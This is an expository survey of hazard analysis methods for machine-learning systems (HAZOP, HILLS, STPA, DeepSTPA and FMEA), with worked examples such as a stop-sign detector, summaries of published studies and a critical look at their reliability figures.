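Guiochet (2016), in *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML*, analyses a robot that helps frail patients stand up and walk. The design intent is that the battery has enough charge for the robot to help the patient stand up and sit down again. Under the guide word "no", the charge is too low but the robot starts anyway, then stops halfway, and the patient may fall. The cause could be a hardware or software failure, or a mistake in the specification. Guiochet recommends calculating the highest possible power consumption in advance and relying on the lowest estimate of the charge. Under "other than", the charge is sufficient but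 the robot calculates that it is not and does not start. This confuses the patient but does no harm.

The standard guide words describe faults in pipes better than faults in cameras. Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, reinterpreted them for systems that detect objects and added "intermittent".

| Guide word | Usual meaning | For a system that detects objects |
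|---|---|---|
| No | The intended result does not happen | Misses an object |
| More | Too much | Reports several objects that are not there |
| Less | Too little | Misses several objects |
| As well as | Something extra happens | Reports one object that is not there |
| Part of | Only some of the intended result happens | Misses part of the scene |
| Reverse | The opposite happens | Gets a pedestrian's direction of movement backwards |
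| Other than | Something different happens | Takes a pedestrian for a fixed object |
| Early | Too soon | Identifies an object so early that the car reacts unnecessarily |
| Late | Too late | Identifies an object too late for the car to react safely |
| Intermittent | Not in the standard list | Finds an object in some images and loses it in others, or keeps changing its class |

### When to use HAZOP, STPA or FMEA

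For much of the early work on autonomous vehicles, researchers at the University of York favour HAZOP and STPA over the FMEAs and fault trees of ISO 26262. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) recommends a method like HAZOP before designers have chosen the components. Once they know the components' properties, they can use FMEA, perhaps with a fault tree.

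One reason is that an FMEA needs parts with known failure modes. Early in the design of a driverless shuttle, the designers may have specified a function such as "keep away from the footpath" but not yet chosen a camera. An analyst can already ask what happens if the shuttle detects the footpath late. Once the designers choose a camera, an FMEA can include that camera's poor performance in low sun.

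The other reason, according to Molloy and McDermid, is that failure-based methods do not examine whether the intended function is safe. HAZOP and STPA can both cover a detector that works as built but misses a person in a dark coat. Molloy and McDermid consider STPA useful for whole vehicles and report that it is increasingly common in the car industry. They prefer HAZOP for perception because information flows from the sensors to the planner much as liquid flows through a pipe.

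The York guidance goes only as far as the requirements for a vehicle's subsystems and leaves learned components to a companion document, so it does not apply guide words to training.

### A HAZOP on three levels

*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues, 2022) applies guide words to training. Its method, HILLS, divides a system with a learned component into three levels, with a HAZOP on each. Its example is an underwater vehicle that uses a camera to find its dock and then docks by itself.

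The *system level* covers the hardware, the users and the flow of data, and mostly keeps the usual guide words. The *ML-lifecycle level* has nodes for steps such as data collection, labelling and deployment. Here "less" and "more" refer to the amount of data, and "part of" means an incomplete structure, definition or setting. At the *inner-ML level*, each node is a layer of the model, or a block of layers if the model has more than five.

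Qi and colleagues also introduced five guide words for the two lower levels: "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "perturbed" and "incapable". "Perturbed" is for data that an attacker has changed, and "incapable" is for data that nobody can label. One row from each level follows.

| | System | ML lifecycle | Inner ML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node | Data transmission from camera to classifier | Labelling | Feature extraction |
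| Deviation | No action | Wrong label | Wrong extraction |
| Result | Erratic trajectory | Low prediction accuracy | Loss of information from the image |
| Cause | Sensor data missing for a moment | A person makes a mistake | Unsuitable settings in a pooling layer |
| Mitigation | Acoustic guidance; a route planned in advance; the largest safe distance when uncertain | Check the labels; keep reliability for critical objects above a set value | Decide whether the model needs the layer; choose a suitable type |

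A *pooling layer* shrinks an image by combining neighbouring values into one. If it combines too many, a thin cable may disappear.

Only the first row ends in a hazard. Qi and colleagues call the results in the other two *latent hazards*, because a wrong label can't directly cause a collision. Suppose people label some pictures of a pier as open water, and the model becomes less accurate and classifies a real pier as open water. This misclassification is a result in the lower-level analysis but a cause in the system-level analysis, where the result is that the vehicle fails to turn and hits the pier.

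Finding these links is the weakest part of the method. Qi and colleagues suggest looking for the same guide word on different levels, such as "no" in "no localisation" and "no action". But a vehicle could take no action because a pier was mislabelled, and this search would miss that link because "wrong label" and "no action" share no guide word. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that experts may choose different words for the same cause and that the matching works only in ideal cases. They also propose a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. Their probabilities are only illustrative, and they consider its practical use an open problem.

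Faults at the inner level are also hard to link to safety. The French group that searched for human-made faults in training could not trace a poor technical choice to its effect on safety, and the pooling row ends with lost information, not an accident. The lifecycle level is more useful. The sample rows list only an attack as a deviation for data collection, but the guide words can uncover others. "Part of" could prompt the team to ask which part of the operating conditions the data cover, and someone might then notice that none of the pedestrian images were taken in winter.

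### From a HAZOP row to a fault tree

In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) studied a similar vehicle in simulation. The vehicle inspects underwater equipment such as pipelines and power cables. It must inspect all of the equipment without colliding with anything or coming too close, and then dock by itself.

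One row of their HAZOP covers the data passed from the object detector to the route planner. For the guide words "wrong value", the cause is a misclassification, and the consequences are erratic navigation, an unsafe distance, a collision or a failed inspection. One mitigation is to set a minimum reliability for the classifier, so the team has to work out that minimum.

A HAZOP row can have several causes and several consequences, so it is hard to convert directly into a fault tree. Dong and colleagues therefore first write *event chains*, each linking one cause to one consequence. In their example, the chain starts with a misclassified piece of equipment and passes through three intermediate events to the loss of a safe distance. The chain then becomes one path in a fault tree with that loss at the top, and the analysts add gates where it meets other paths.

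To find the classifier's minimum reliability, analysts can start with a tolerable probability for the top event and work down the tree.

But Dong and colleagues do not have a tolerable probability to start from. They suggest the vehicle should be at least as safe as the human divers and remote-controlled robots that do such work now. They found too little data on how safe those are, and urge the industry to collect it. They therefore never derive a number that the classifier has to meet.

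### Estimating how often the classifier is wrong

The other half of the study estimates the classifier's reliability as the probability λ that it gets the next input wrong. This measure is essentially Pai's probability of failure for the taxiway-sign detector. It depends on the *operational profile*, which describes how likely each input is to occur in use.

An ordinary test checks only the images in the test set. Dong and colleagues also check the surroundings of each image by altering it slightly many times and counting how often the model still gives the right answer. This share is the model's *local robustness*. They divide the possible inputs into small cells and add up the results:

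λ = Σᵢ Opᵢ · λᵢ

Opᵢ is the probability that an input falls into cell i, and λᵢ is the share of that cell's inputs that the model gets wrong. For example, if 2 percent of inputs fall into a cell and the model gets half of them wrong, the cell adds 1 percentage point to λ.

The demonstration applies the procedure to points in a square with sides of length 1. Each point belongs to one of two classes, which could stand for red and green traffic lights.

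1. They use the distances between points of different classes to decide how small the cells must be. This gives a limit of 0.004013, so they choose cells 0.004 wide, which makes 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells. They assume that each cell has only one correct class.
2. They estimate the operational profile by *kernel density estimation*. This places a small hill over every data point and adds up the hills, so that cells with many points nearby get a high probability.
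3. They pick random points in each cell and count the model's mistakes. If the cell contains labelled data, they know the correct class. If it is empty, they take the class that the model itself chooses most often. A cell with contradictory labels counts as entirely wrong.
4. They multiply the two numbers for each cell, add up the products, and calculate an upper bound that allows for uncertainty.

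Images have too many dimensions to test every cell. Each image from the underwater vehicle has 256 × 256 pixels with three colour values each, or 196,608 numbers. Dong and colleagues therefore train a *variational autoencoder*, a network that compresses each image into eight numbers and can approximately reconstruct it from them. They estimate the operational profile from the compressed images. They then sample regions around the images and calculate a weighted average of the error rates, giving more weight to images that are common under the profile.

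### The published numbers

The study compares λ with the ordinary test error on three sets of points and two public image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). In *adversarial training*, engineers train the model on images they have altered to make it fail.

| Data | Training | Test error | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points, main example | Normal | 1.80% | 0.49% |
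| Points, sparse | Normal | 8.00% | 0.83% |
| Points, dense | Normal | 0.79% | 0.52% |
| MNIST | Normal | 2.35% | 0.047% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 2.12% | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10 | Normal | 8.54% | 31.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 16.28% | 9.7% |

The CIFAR-10 results are the best argument for the method. The normally trained model misclassifies fewer than one in ten test images, but nearly a third when the evaluation includes slightly altered images. Adversarial training makes the test error worse but λ much better, so an engineer who looked only at the test error would choose the more fragile model.

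The very low estimates are less convincing. Dong and colleagues assume that the data represent the conditions of use. If so, the test error is already an estimate of λ, but for the sparse points it is nearly ten times as high as theirs. They attribute such gaps to the robustness of the models, but their treatment of empty cells could also be responsible. In an empty cell, the model's own majority prediction counts as correct, so a model that is wrong throughout the cell gets a perfect score there. This explanation fits the much smaller gap for the dense points, which leave fewer cells empty.

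If the dataset represents the conditions of use, the weighted average for images counts common images twice, because they get extra weight and are already more numerous in a random sample. Suppose 90 percent of images show clear water, where the model is always right, and 10 percent show murky water, where it is wrong one time in ten. The true error rate is 1 percent. If clear-water images also get nine times the weight, the calculated error rate is about 0.12 percent.

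The upper bounds for the points don't match the published formula either. The formula adds 1.96 times the square root of the variance to the estimate. In the main example, the estimate is 0.004891 and the variance is 0.000004, which gives a bound of about 0.0088. The study reports 0.004899, which would be right only if 0.000004 were the standard deviation.

Other tests gave mixed results. For a medical tool with only 11 inputs, the method agreed with a direct count from 100,000 random samples. For the underwater vehicle, Dong and colleagues plot λ against the number of sampled regions and show that adversarial training improves λ. But they warn that the same training may have reduced the reliability of a wheeled robot that recognises traffic signs. The robot's average precision for one-way signs fell from 0.99 to 0.52.

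### Seven assumptions

Dong and colleagues list the assumptions behind the estimate. The examples in the second column are illustrative.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Inputs of different classes always differ by some minimum distance, which the data reveal | New images of two classes are more alike than any in the dataset |
| The dataset represents the conditions of use | The images come from a simulated pool, and the vehicle works in a murky harbour |
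| All inputs in a small region have the same correct class | The region contains the boundary between two classes |
| The model does better than chance in every region | It always takes a certain kind of cable for seaweed |
| All inputs in a region are equally likely | Real changes in light follow patterns, unlike random noise |
| The estimates for different regions are independent | One gap in the training data affects many regions |
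| Sampling causes most of the uncertainty | The estimate of the operational profile is itself poor |

The second assumption matters most for faults in the development process. A dataset with no winter images would produce an operational profile with almost no winter, so failures in the snow would hardly affect λ. Dong and colleagues suggest correcting an unrepresentative dataset with expert knowledge, simulated images or data from similar products. But somebody first has to notice that winter is missing, so the HAZOP of data collection should come before the estimate of λ.

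The estimate is also limited to whether the model classifies an object correctly when it first appears. Dong and colleagues leave tracking, the object's position and the timing of the detection to future work. A fault tree for the whole detector would need figures for these too.

### What guide words find and what they cost

In 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Molloy and McDermid use the accident to illustrate two guide words. The detection was "late" because the system identified her as a pedestrian only 1.2 seconds before impact. It was also "intermittent" because the system kept reclassifying her. Each time, it discarded the record of her movements and could not predict her path properly.

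A prefilled FMEA of the training pipeline could easily miss this. It might have a row for a model that misclassifies pedestrians, and the team would look for the cause in the data or the labels. But the software around the model discarded the record. The guide word "intermittent" leads an analyst to ask what that software does when the class changes. The example doesn't prove that a team would have found the problem in time, because Molloy and McDermid chose the guide word after such failures had happened. Hawkins and colleagues have since included "intermittent" in the York guidance, along with "erroneous but credible", for wrong information that looks plausible.

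There is some evidence from analysis done before any accident. For the walking robot, Guiochet compared HAZOP with an earlier workshop in which a safety analyst and robotics experts looked for hazards. The workshop found 6 hazards, and the HAZOP found those and 10 more. One new hazard was that the robot could get in the way of medical staff in an emergency, which can happen even when every part works correctly. However, Guiochet's own laboratory developed the method, and the detailed diagrams that the HAZOP analyst used may explain some of the difference. Nobody compared HAZOP with a prefilled FMEA.

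This method produces many combinations to consider. For a mobile factory robot, one analyst considered 2,520 deviations in less than half a month and made recommendations for 86 of them. If that means 80 working hours, the analyst spent about two minutes on each deviation. Guiochet limited the effort by having one trained person do most of the analysis and experts check it, whereas a classic HAZOP brings the experts together for workshops.

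The analysis also left out environmental conditions such as light, which Guiochet acknowledges can change the deviations and their consequences. Repeating the analysis for three light levels would triple the number to 7,560, but an analyst can hardly leave light out when studying a camera-based detector. Molloy and McDermid recommend choosing a suitable level of detail and noting when a guide word only repeats an earlier result, as "less" often does after "no".

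Engineers from several fields learned Guiochet's method within a few days, but turning the completed tables into a useful list of hazards still required an experienced safety analyst. A prefilled FMEA requires less of this work because it already lists typical failures.

Language models could take over some of the routine work. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them on the hazard analysis and risk assessment of ISO 26262, using 3,000 cases from industry. The models often wrote plausible descriptions of hazards but were poor at rating them. The best macro-F1 score for ASILs was 0.261, where 1 would mean that every rating was right. The models often left out decisive details of the driving situation and misjudged whether a driver could prevent the harm. The paper recommends that experts concentrate on checking those two points.

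## STPA and FMEA applied to machine-learning development

In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), an analyst identifies who or what is in control of a system and determines when a command, or the lack of one, would be dangerous. A HAZOP instead covers what flows between the system's parts. Because the controller in STPA can be a computer, a pilot or a manager, an analyst can apply the method to the people who develop a model as well as to a car.

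In the early 2000s, Nancy Leveson of MIT proposed the view of accidents behind STPA. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) illustrates it with an incident in which nothing broke. A rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The device disabled cars parked on moving ferries, which brought the ferry system to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

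### The steps of STPA

STPA begins with *losses*, which are outcomes that stakeholders consider unacceptable, such as a death, a damaged vehicle or a leak of private data. The analyst then lists the *hazards*, which are states of the whole system that will lead to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions, such as two aircraft flying too close together. Brake failure does not count as a hazard because it is a possible cause of one. Leveson and Thomas recommend listing no more than seven to ten hazards. The analyst then inverts each hazard to get a *constraint*, for example that aircraft must keep a minimum distance apart.

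The second step is to draw the *control structure*, a diagram of feedback loops. Each controller sends *control actions* down to whatever it controls and receives *feedback* from it. A controller has rules for making decisions and a *process model*, its internal representation of whatever it controls. Controllers with more authority go higher in the diagram. An arrow means that a controller can send a command, but the analyst does not assume that anyone obeys it.

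Missing feedback can cause surprising problems. The pedals of a flight simulator at the University of Graz kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted in real aircraft. The simulator did not reproduce the slight dip of an aircraft's nose as it comes to a stop, so pilots braked harder and longer than necessary. The best remedy was to correct the software rather than buy stronger pedals.

In the third step, the analyst looks for *unsafe control actions*. A control action can be unsafe in four ways:

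1. The controller does not provide it.
2. The controller provides it.
3. It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
4. It stops too soon or lasts too long.

Leveson and Thomas consider this list provably complete. Each entry must specify the controller, the action, how the action is unsafe, the situation and the resulting hazard. For example, an automatic brake controller brakes during a normal takeoff, so the aircraft cannot accelerate enough. The entry must describe the real situation. If the controller brakes because it wrongly registers the takeoff as a landing, that error is a cause and belongs in the next step.

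The fourth step is to write *loss scenarios*, which explain why a controller might act unsafely, or why a safe command might have no effect. In an example from Thomas (2024), a spacecraft's computer switches off the landing thrusters in mid-air because the legs vibrated as they unfolded and the sensors registered this as a touchdown. Beginners often get stuck at this step, so Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a more formal procedure.

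The analysts derive further constraints from the scenarios and repeat the steps as the design changes. They don't estimate probabilities. STPA is a worst-case method, so they list an unsafe action even if a safeguard already exists.

### A control structure for developing a model

Suppose a manufacturer retrains its stop-sign detector every few months. The losses include deaths and injuries, and one hazard is a car entering a junction without stopping at a stop sign. The system under analysis includes both the cars and the people who develop the detector. The following control structure is an illustration.

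| Controller | Controls | Control actions | Feedback it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release manager | The two teams, and which model the cars use | Approve, reject or withdraw a model; set priorities | Test results, contents and age of the test set, failures on the road |
| Data team | Training and test sets | Request, label, add and remove images | Signs that the model misses, changes on the roads |
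| Monitoring team | What the cars record | Choose which events the cars report | Camera images, mismatches with the map, complaints |

The release manager is at the top of the diagram, the two teams are side by side below, and the datasets and cars are at the bottom. The manager sends instructions down to the teams, and they send reports back up. The monitoring team also sends information sideways to the data team, which doesn't have to act on it.

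According to Leveson and Thomas, drawing the diagram is sometimes enough to make a flaw obvious. For example, if the monitoring team reports failures on the road only to the data team, the release manager decides whether a model is safe without the feedback needed for that decision.

### Approving a retrained model on stale test data

The release manager's most important action is to approve a model. It can be unsafe in all four ways.

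| Kind | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not provided | The manager does not approve a model that corrects a dangerous weakness in the current one |
| Provided | The manager approves a model when the test set no longer represents the roads |
| Wrong time or order | The manager approves a model before the tests on the car's own computer are complete |
| Wrong duration | The manager leaves an approval in force after the road signs have changed |

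The fourth kind applies only to actions that continue over time. An approval qualifies because it remains in force until the manager withdraws it.

The scenario in the second row could happen as follows. In March, a road authority introduces a new type of temporary stop sign, and the cars fail to recognise it. The monitoring team tells the data team, which adds 40 pictures of the sign to the training set. The engineers retrain the model and test it on images from two years ago. The model scores 0.93, above the required 0.90, and the manager approves it.

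But 40 pictures were too few, and the new model still misses the sign. If 1 percent of stop signs are of the new type, the car from the earlier example misses two of them per 1,000 miles, twice the number its engineers allowed. The test score does not reflect these misses because none of the test images show the new sign.

An analyst would now ask why the manager might approve the model, and why a refusal might not help.

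| Loss scenario | Constraint |
|---|---|
| The manager believes the test set is current because the test report contains only a score | Every test report must state the dates, places and sign types in the test set |
| The monitoring team reports the new sign only to the data team | The manager must receive all reports of missed signs before each release |
| The manager knows the test set is old, but the release rule requires only a score of 0.90 | The rule must also require a test on every sign type that the monitoring team has reported |
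| The manager rejects the model, but a program installs it automatically | The program must refuse any model without a recorded approval |

In the first scenario, as in the spacecraft's early shutdown, the controller makes a reasonable decision based on a false belief. In the third, the controller's belief is correct, but the rule it follows is bad.

A team could also find the stale test set with a process FMEA, listing "validate model" as the step and "test data out of date" as the cause. The team might then collect pictures of the new sign and lower the ratings. That would solve this year's problem, but the next new sign could go unnoticed because the manager still wouldn't hear about it. To do the STPA, the team has to ask who knew about the sign and who needed to know. The STPA doesn't help the team decide which of the four scenarios is most likely, or how many pictures of the sign a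 good test requires.

### DeepSTPA

Few published STPA analyses of learned components would have covered the release manager. In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) selected 31 of 144 papers that combined STPA with learning systems. Only two of the 31 modelled the development process, while the rest covered only the system in operation.

Qi and colleagues consider this a major gap, because observing failures in use is often not enough to find their causes in a learned component. They also found that none of the papers examined what happens inside the model.

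DeepSTPA extends STPA with two sets of control loops. One covers the life cycle, from data preparation through training and evaluation to deployment, and the other covers the layers of the model. DeepSTPA also divides STPA's second kind of unsafe control action into "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete" and "perturbed", which are four of the five guide words that HILLS added to HAZOP.

The example is an emergency braking system that learns by trial and error in simulation. For each situation s and each possible action a, a network estimates Q(s, a), the total reward that the system can expect in future. The system then usually chooses the action with the highest estimate:

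a* = argmaxₐ Q(s, a)

Suppose the true values are 8 for braking and 5 for driving on. If the network estimates 9 for driving on, the car doesn't brake.

An ordinary STPA would identify that the braking component can give the wrong signal. With DeepSTPA, an analyst can trace that signal to causes inside the component, such as a gap between the estimated and true values or a layer that discards too much of its input. The analyst can also trace it to decisions by the developers, who may have left a secondary goal out of the reward or chosen unsuitable training settings.

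The steps back to the developers are more convincing than the entries for layers, which look more like rows of a design FMEA. A layer that discards too much information isn't giving a command in any useful sense. A developer chose its settings months earlier, and that choice is the unsafe control action. The resulting safety requirements are also very general. Qi and colleagues recommend more varied training data and a balance between trying new actions and repeating successful ones, but set no values that an assessor could check.

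They compared DeepSTPA with an earlier STPA of emergency braking. They rated DeepSTPA as comprehensive in its coverage of hazards and causes but high in cost and difficulty, and ordinary STPA as partial in coverage but low in cost and difficulty. These ratings are their own judgements, and they gave no counts of hazards or hours. Since DeepSTPA includes development and the earlier analysis did not, it was almost certain to find more there.

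Researchers are still adapting STPA. *RL-STPA* (2026) also starts from the premise that its steps map clearly onto engineered parts but must be reinterpreted for systems that learn how to act.

### Both methods on a text-to-image pipeline

*Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) is the closest thing to a direct comparison of FMEA and STPA on a development pipeline. It applies both methods to three parts of a text-to-image pipeline: preparing the training data, combining the model with filters in a product, and use by an artist.

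They first held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who develop, evaluate or release such models. The lead author then applied each method to each part, producing six analyses that took 10 to 12 hours each, and three colleagues commented on them. They used the standard forms of both methods, without adapting them to social or ethical problems.

| Part of the pipeline | Failure modes from FMEA | Unsafe control actions from STPA | Example from FMEA | Example from STPA |
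|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing data | 22 | 22 | Some sensitive data pass through the filter | Requirements for the filters arrive too late |
| Combining model and filters | 14 | 16 | The prompt filter fails on Arabic in Latin letters | New filters are not ready when the product launches |
| Use by a filmmaker | 11 | 9 | None of the generated images is suitable | The client sends the requirements late |
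| Total | 47 | 47 | | |

The equal totals mean little because a failure mode and an unsafe control action are different units, and Rismani and colleagues did not try to make either list complete. The same person also led all six analyses from the same notes, so ideas from one analysis could easily have carried over into another.

The analyst applied FMEA to six data-filtering steps in the published description of Parti, an image generator. These steps remove material such as sensitive records, text in other languages and sexual images. For each step, the analyst considered what would happen if the filter did nothing, removed too little, removed too much or did something unexpected. Twelve of the 22 failure modes had clear social or ethical consequences, and the other ten mainly affected image quality.

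A complete failure to filter sensitive data had a risk priority number (RPN) of 80, while partial filtering had an RPN of 315. The complete failure is worse, but someone would probably notice it before training began. The team would notice partial filtering only if the finished model reproduced private information.

The STPA of the same stage began with six losses, including diversity, quality and reputation. Its controllers were the product team, the team responsible for ethical and legal requirements, and the automatic filters. The analyst examined four of the six control actions in the diagram.

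Both methods identified filters that remove too much or too little. Both also revealed that a filter that removes foreign languages may remove new English words, a problem Rismani and colleagues had not found in earlier publications. Many such words come from marginalised groups, so the finished model might not understand artists from those groups.

STPA identified problems between people that the FMEA did not. In the data stage, the product team might receive its requirements too late to build the filters. In the product, the team that adjusts the image generator never sees the output filter's results, so it can't learn which pictures the filter blocks. The FMEA covered technical failures such as slow image generation, which matches none of the unsafe actions listed for STPA in the paper's appendix.

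The overlap is hard to measure precisely. The appendix prints eight of the 16 unsafe actions for the combined product and repeats the same eight under the heading for data preparation, so nobody outside the project can match the two complete lists.

Some of the differences also come from how the analyst scoped each analysis. The FMEA of data preparation began with the first filter, so it had no step in which requirements could arrive late. The ML FMEA begins with data requests and includes late ones. The FMEA of the filmmaker's work covered only entering descriptions, generating pictures and choosing among them, while the STPA included the client, who appears in the filmmaker's process only when the storyboard is ready to share. An analyst using FMEA could have found the same problems with a longer list of steps, but would have had to think of including those steps.

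Rismani and colleagues left the original data collection, the model's structure and its evaluation out of all six analyses. The comparison therefore doesn't test whether either method would have found the stale test data. They also had no list of real faults to check their findings against, so they compared them with published concerns.

### From social risks to safety functions

The text-to-image study concerned social and ethical risks, not certified safety functions. One of the losses it covered was "loss of creativity", which would not belong in the safety case for a brake. An image generator also has no ASIL, no permitted failure rate and no assessor who must accept the analysis.

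The same kinds of problem can occur in other projects. For example, a safety team can deliver its requirements late, or a car's data team can filter out images that the model needs. The 47 findings per method and the RPNs are specific to this analysis. Ten hours was enough for a demonstration by someone outside the development team, but the manufacturer of a safety function would need more time, its own experts and much more detail.

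Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, came closer to safety functions. They applied STPA to the development and use of two medical systems, and also to image generation. One medical system warns doctors that a premature baby may have sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The other learns how much insulin an artificial pancreas should give. For both medical systems, the first loss listed is death or injury.

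For the sepsis warning, the controllers include the people who collect and process the data. They might choose the wrong clinical measurements, causing the model to learn misleading patterns. Later, a doctor might misunderstand an alarm and order the wrong test, an error that checking the model's accuracy would not reveal. The diagram also depends on hospital policy. If doctors are free to ignore the alarm, it is feedback, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, the warning system in effect controls the doctors.

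Rismani and colleagues found two recurring scenarios that match the stop-sign example. In the first, the people who train a model often have no feedback loop with those who created its dataset. In the second, retraining or wider use can change a system faster than its safeguards change. They describe the second as unique to AI, which is doubtful because an ordinary software update can also make a safeguard obsolete. But retraining makes such changes more frequent and harder to understand from the code.

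These cases make it more plausible that STPA suits safety-related development, but both medical systems were still being developed. The sepsis analysis relied mainly on one published article and a preliminary meeting with the developers. Rismani and colleagues did not carry out an FMEA of either system for comparison.

### What thirty practitioners thought

A method also has to fit the way a company works. Between June and August 2022, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies who assess, manage or research the social and ethical risks of machine learning. Eleven were researchers, nine advisers or analysts, eight managers and two engineers. The interviewer explained each method for about five minutes, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, then discussed it with the participant for about ten minutes.

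The participants agreed strongly that both methods would give their work a useful structure. They often did their assessments differently for each product, and companies had no common definition of the risks.

| | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| What they liked | Ordered steps; resembles exercises they already do | Starts with losses; includes people and other systems |
| What worried them | Easy to overlook how and where people use the model | Arrows for control and feedback simplify social relations too much |
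| Difficulty with a model | Its functions have no clear boundaries inside a large network | Hard to draw the inside of a model as a control structure |
| Adoption | More familiar | Needs more training and cooperation between teams |

Some suggested that an FMEA should list the steps of the pipeline instead of the functions of the model, an approach later used in the ML FMEA. Some wanted to see evidence that STPA works before trying it. One research scientist said it was very difficult even to get people to write down a model of the entire system.

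The main obstacles came mostly from how companies work rather than from the methods. Companies reward product teams for launching products, and a risk analysis can delay a launch. It was often unclear who had to assess a dataset that several teams used, and the people who found a problem did not always have the power to fix it. One product manager thought companies would have to hire "an entirely new type of person".

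These were first impressions from people without expertise in safety engineering. They are good evidence of how software companies might react, but weaker for carmakers, which already employ safety engineers and have to satisfy assessors. Carmakers could still face the conflict over launch dates, especially if the machine-learning team comes from a software company.

Martelaro and colleagues, whom the interview study cites, were less optimistic. After interviewing eight practitioners, they concluded that existing hazard-analysis tools could not readily support machine learning.

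### The case for each method

Leveson and Thomas argue that FMEA and fault trees divide a system into parts or chains of events, analyse these separately and combine the results. This works if the parts behave the same way alone as they do together, and if feedback loops do not affect them. Software and people often violate these conditions. In a training pipeline, for instance, a data team may check images less carefully because it knows another team will test the model. An FMEA that lists the two teams in separate rows would not show this dependence.

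They also recommend STPA because engineers can start before a design exists, when changes are cheap. They claim that in every comparison they know of, STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found and many more, at a much lower cost. In some cases, the analysts did not know about an accident that had already happened, and only STPA found its cause.

This claim needs independent support. Leveson and Thomas wrote the handbook for their own method, and for evidence they refer readers to presentations at MIT's workshops on it. At least one controlled experiment has compared STPA with FMEA and fault trees. In the text-to-image study, an analysis took 10 to 12 hours with either method. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) uses STPA for software with machine learning because the method covers both technical and human factors. But the paper also cites research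 that found STPA too slow for rapid development and noted that developers often lack the expertise to use it.

The case for FMEA is more practical. Rismani and colleagues found it especially comprehensive for analysing processes, because the analyst must examine every step. The people who prepare the data know those steps and can analyse them without outside help, whereas an STPA needs someone who understands how all the teams and models fit together. Each row of an FMEA also has a rating and a person responsible, so a manager can see what to do next. An analyst can rank STPA results only by the losses they lead to, so every scenario that could kill someone ranks equally.

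Rismani and colleagues suggest starting STPA before FMEA, since it is usually harder to change how teams work together than to change a single step. For the stop-sign detector, the manufacturer could draw the control structure first and find that the release manager receives no reports from the road. It could then add "report to release manager" to the steps of its process FMEA, with a failure mode, a control and a deadline.

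### Standards that refer to STPA

MIT's list *STPA in Industry Standards and Processes* includes documents from several industries. The role of STPA in them varies.

| Document | Field | Connection with STPA |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448, listed in its 2019 version | Cars | A method for assessing the intended function |
| SAE J3187 | Cars | Recommended practice for STPA itself |
| SAE J3187A | Any industry | Revision of J3187 with a wider scope |
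| SAE AIR6913 | Civil aircraft | Guidance on STPA in development and safety assessment |
| RTCA DO-356A | Aircraft security | A variant of STPA for cybersecurity |
| IEC 63187 | Defence | Framework for safety-critical electronic systems |
| UL 2800-1 (2022) | Connected medical devices | Mentions STPA for analysing hazards and control loops |
| NEI 20-07, public draft | Nuclear power | Outlines STPA for digital control systems |

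The list also includes ISO 26262 and the aviation documents ARP4754 and ARP4761, without details. ISO/PAS 8800 belongs on it too, because its Annex E contains an STPA example.

A document can refer to STPA without requiring its use. SAE J3187, for instance, is only a recommended practice. An engineer can cite these documents to show an assessor that STPA is an accepted method. None of the listed entries mentions model training, so the engineer would still have to explain why the release manager and the data team belong in the control structure.

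## How the analyses themselves are tested

A reference to FMEA or STPA in a standard doesn't show that the method works. In the example of the overgrown stop signs, the team might never think of ivy. It might think of ivy but misjudge how often the problem occurs or what the car will do. Or it might get both right but rely on an image check that doesn't find the gap. Researchers have studied whether analyses find the important failures, whether their ratings are right and whether the controls work, but mostly in products without learned components.

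### A controlled experiment with 21 students

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared fault trees, FMEA and STPA. Three groups of seven students at the University of Stuttgart analysed a train's door control, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft's collision-avoidance system. Each group used each method once, on a different system, with about two hours of training and two hours for the analysis.

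At the end of each session, the group agreed on a list of safety requirements for the software. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner divided the number of requirements on each list by the total for all three methods and called the result *recall*. They also sorted the requirements into types, such as those about missing inputs or wrong outputs, and counted how many types each method covered.

| Method | Recall | Types covered | Minutes |
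|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | 23.1% | 40.0% | 88 |
| FMEA | 32.6% | 63.3% | 94 |
| STPA | 44.3% | 70.0% | 116 |

The students found about a third more requirements with STPA than with FMEA, and nearly twice as many as with fault trees. These differences in recall, 12 and 21 percentage points respectively, were statistically significant. STPA took 22 minutes longer than FMEA but produced slightly more requirements per minute. The students found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use.

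The recall figures add up to exactly 100 percent. Either no two methods led to the same requirement, which is unlikely, or the total counts shared requirements more than once. If all three lists for a system had been identical, each method would have scored 33 percent. The figures therefore compare the lengths of the lists. They don't show what share of the real dangers the students found, and they give a trivial requirement as much weight as a vital one.

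The experiment was also small. It produced only nine lists, three for each method, so one very good student could have affected the result. The types of requirement came partly from a scheme by Nancy Leveson, which may have favoured her method, STPA. But the STPA groups used nearly all their two hours and might have found more with extra time.

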